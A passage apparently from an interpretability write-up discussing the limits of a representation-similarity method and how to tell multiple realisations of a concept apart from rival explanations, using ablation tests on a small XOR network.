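The method doesn't identify the shared interpretation, and it depends on a correct list of components that don't matter. If the circuit omits a backup, the altered components may include it, and the method would then count variants as the same even though they differ in a realisation the analyst overlooked. Its linear measure may also miss similarities between curved representations. The removal tests should therefore come first. Congruity could then help check whether a list found in one model applies to a larger one.

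### Several realisations or several explanations

A network can have several realisations of a concept at the same time, and a complete list has to include every one. An analyst may also have several rival explanations of the network, but that is a fact about the available evidence. Rival explanations describe the same network in incompatible ways, so adding them together would count the same neurons more than once.

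The circuit search alone finds 45,543 explanations of the XOR network, but the network has only one or two independent ways to compute XOR. Every circuit has to pass through both hidden layers, and with the usual activation functions it needs at least three of the six hidden neurons to compute XOR. At most two of the 85 circuits can therefore run on entirely separate neurons.

An analyst who has two different lists can test them against each other by first removing everything on one list. If the concept survives through parts that appear only on the other, both lists are incomplete and the analyst should merge them. If the concept disappears, the lists probably describe the same parts under different names, or share a part that both depend on. Next, the analyst can look for a swap or a removal for which the two lists predict different outputs, as with the two labels for the small XOR network.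 If the analyst finds none, they should report both lists as explanations of one network and not count their entries as additional realisations.
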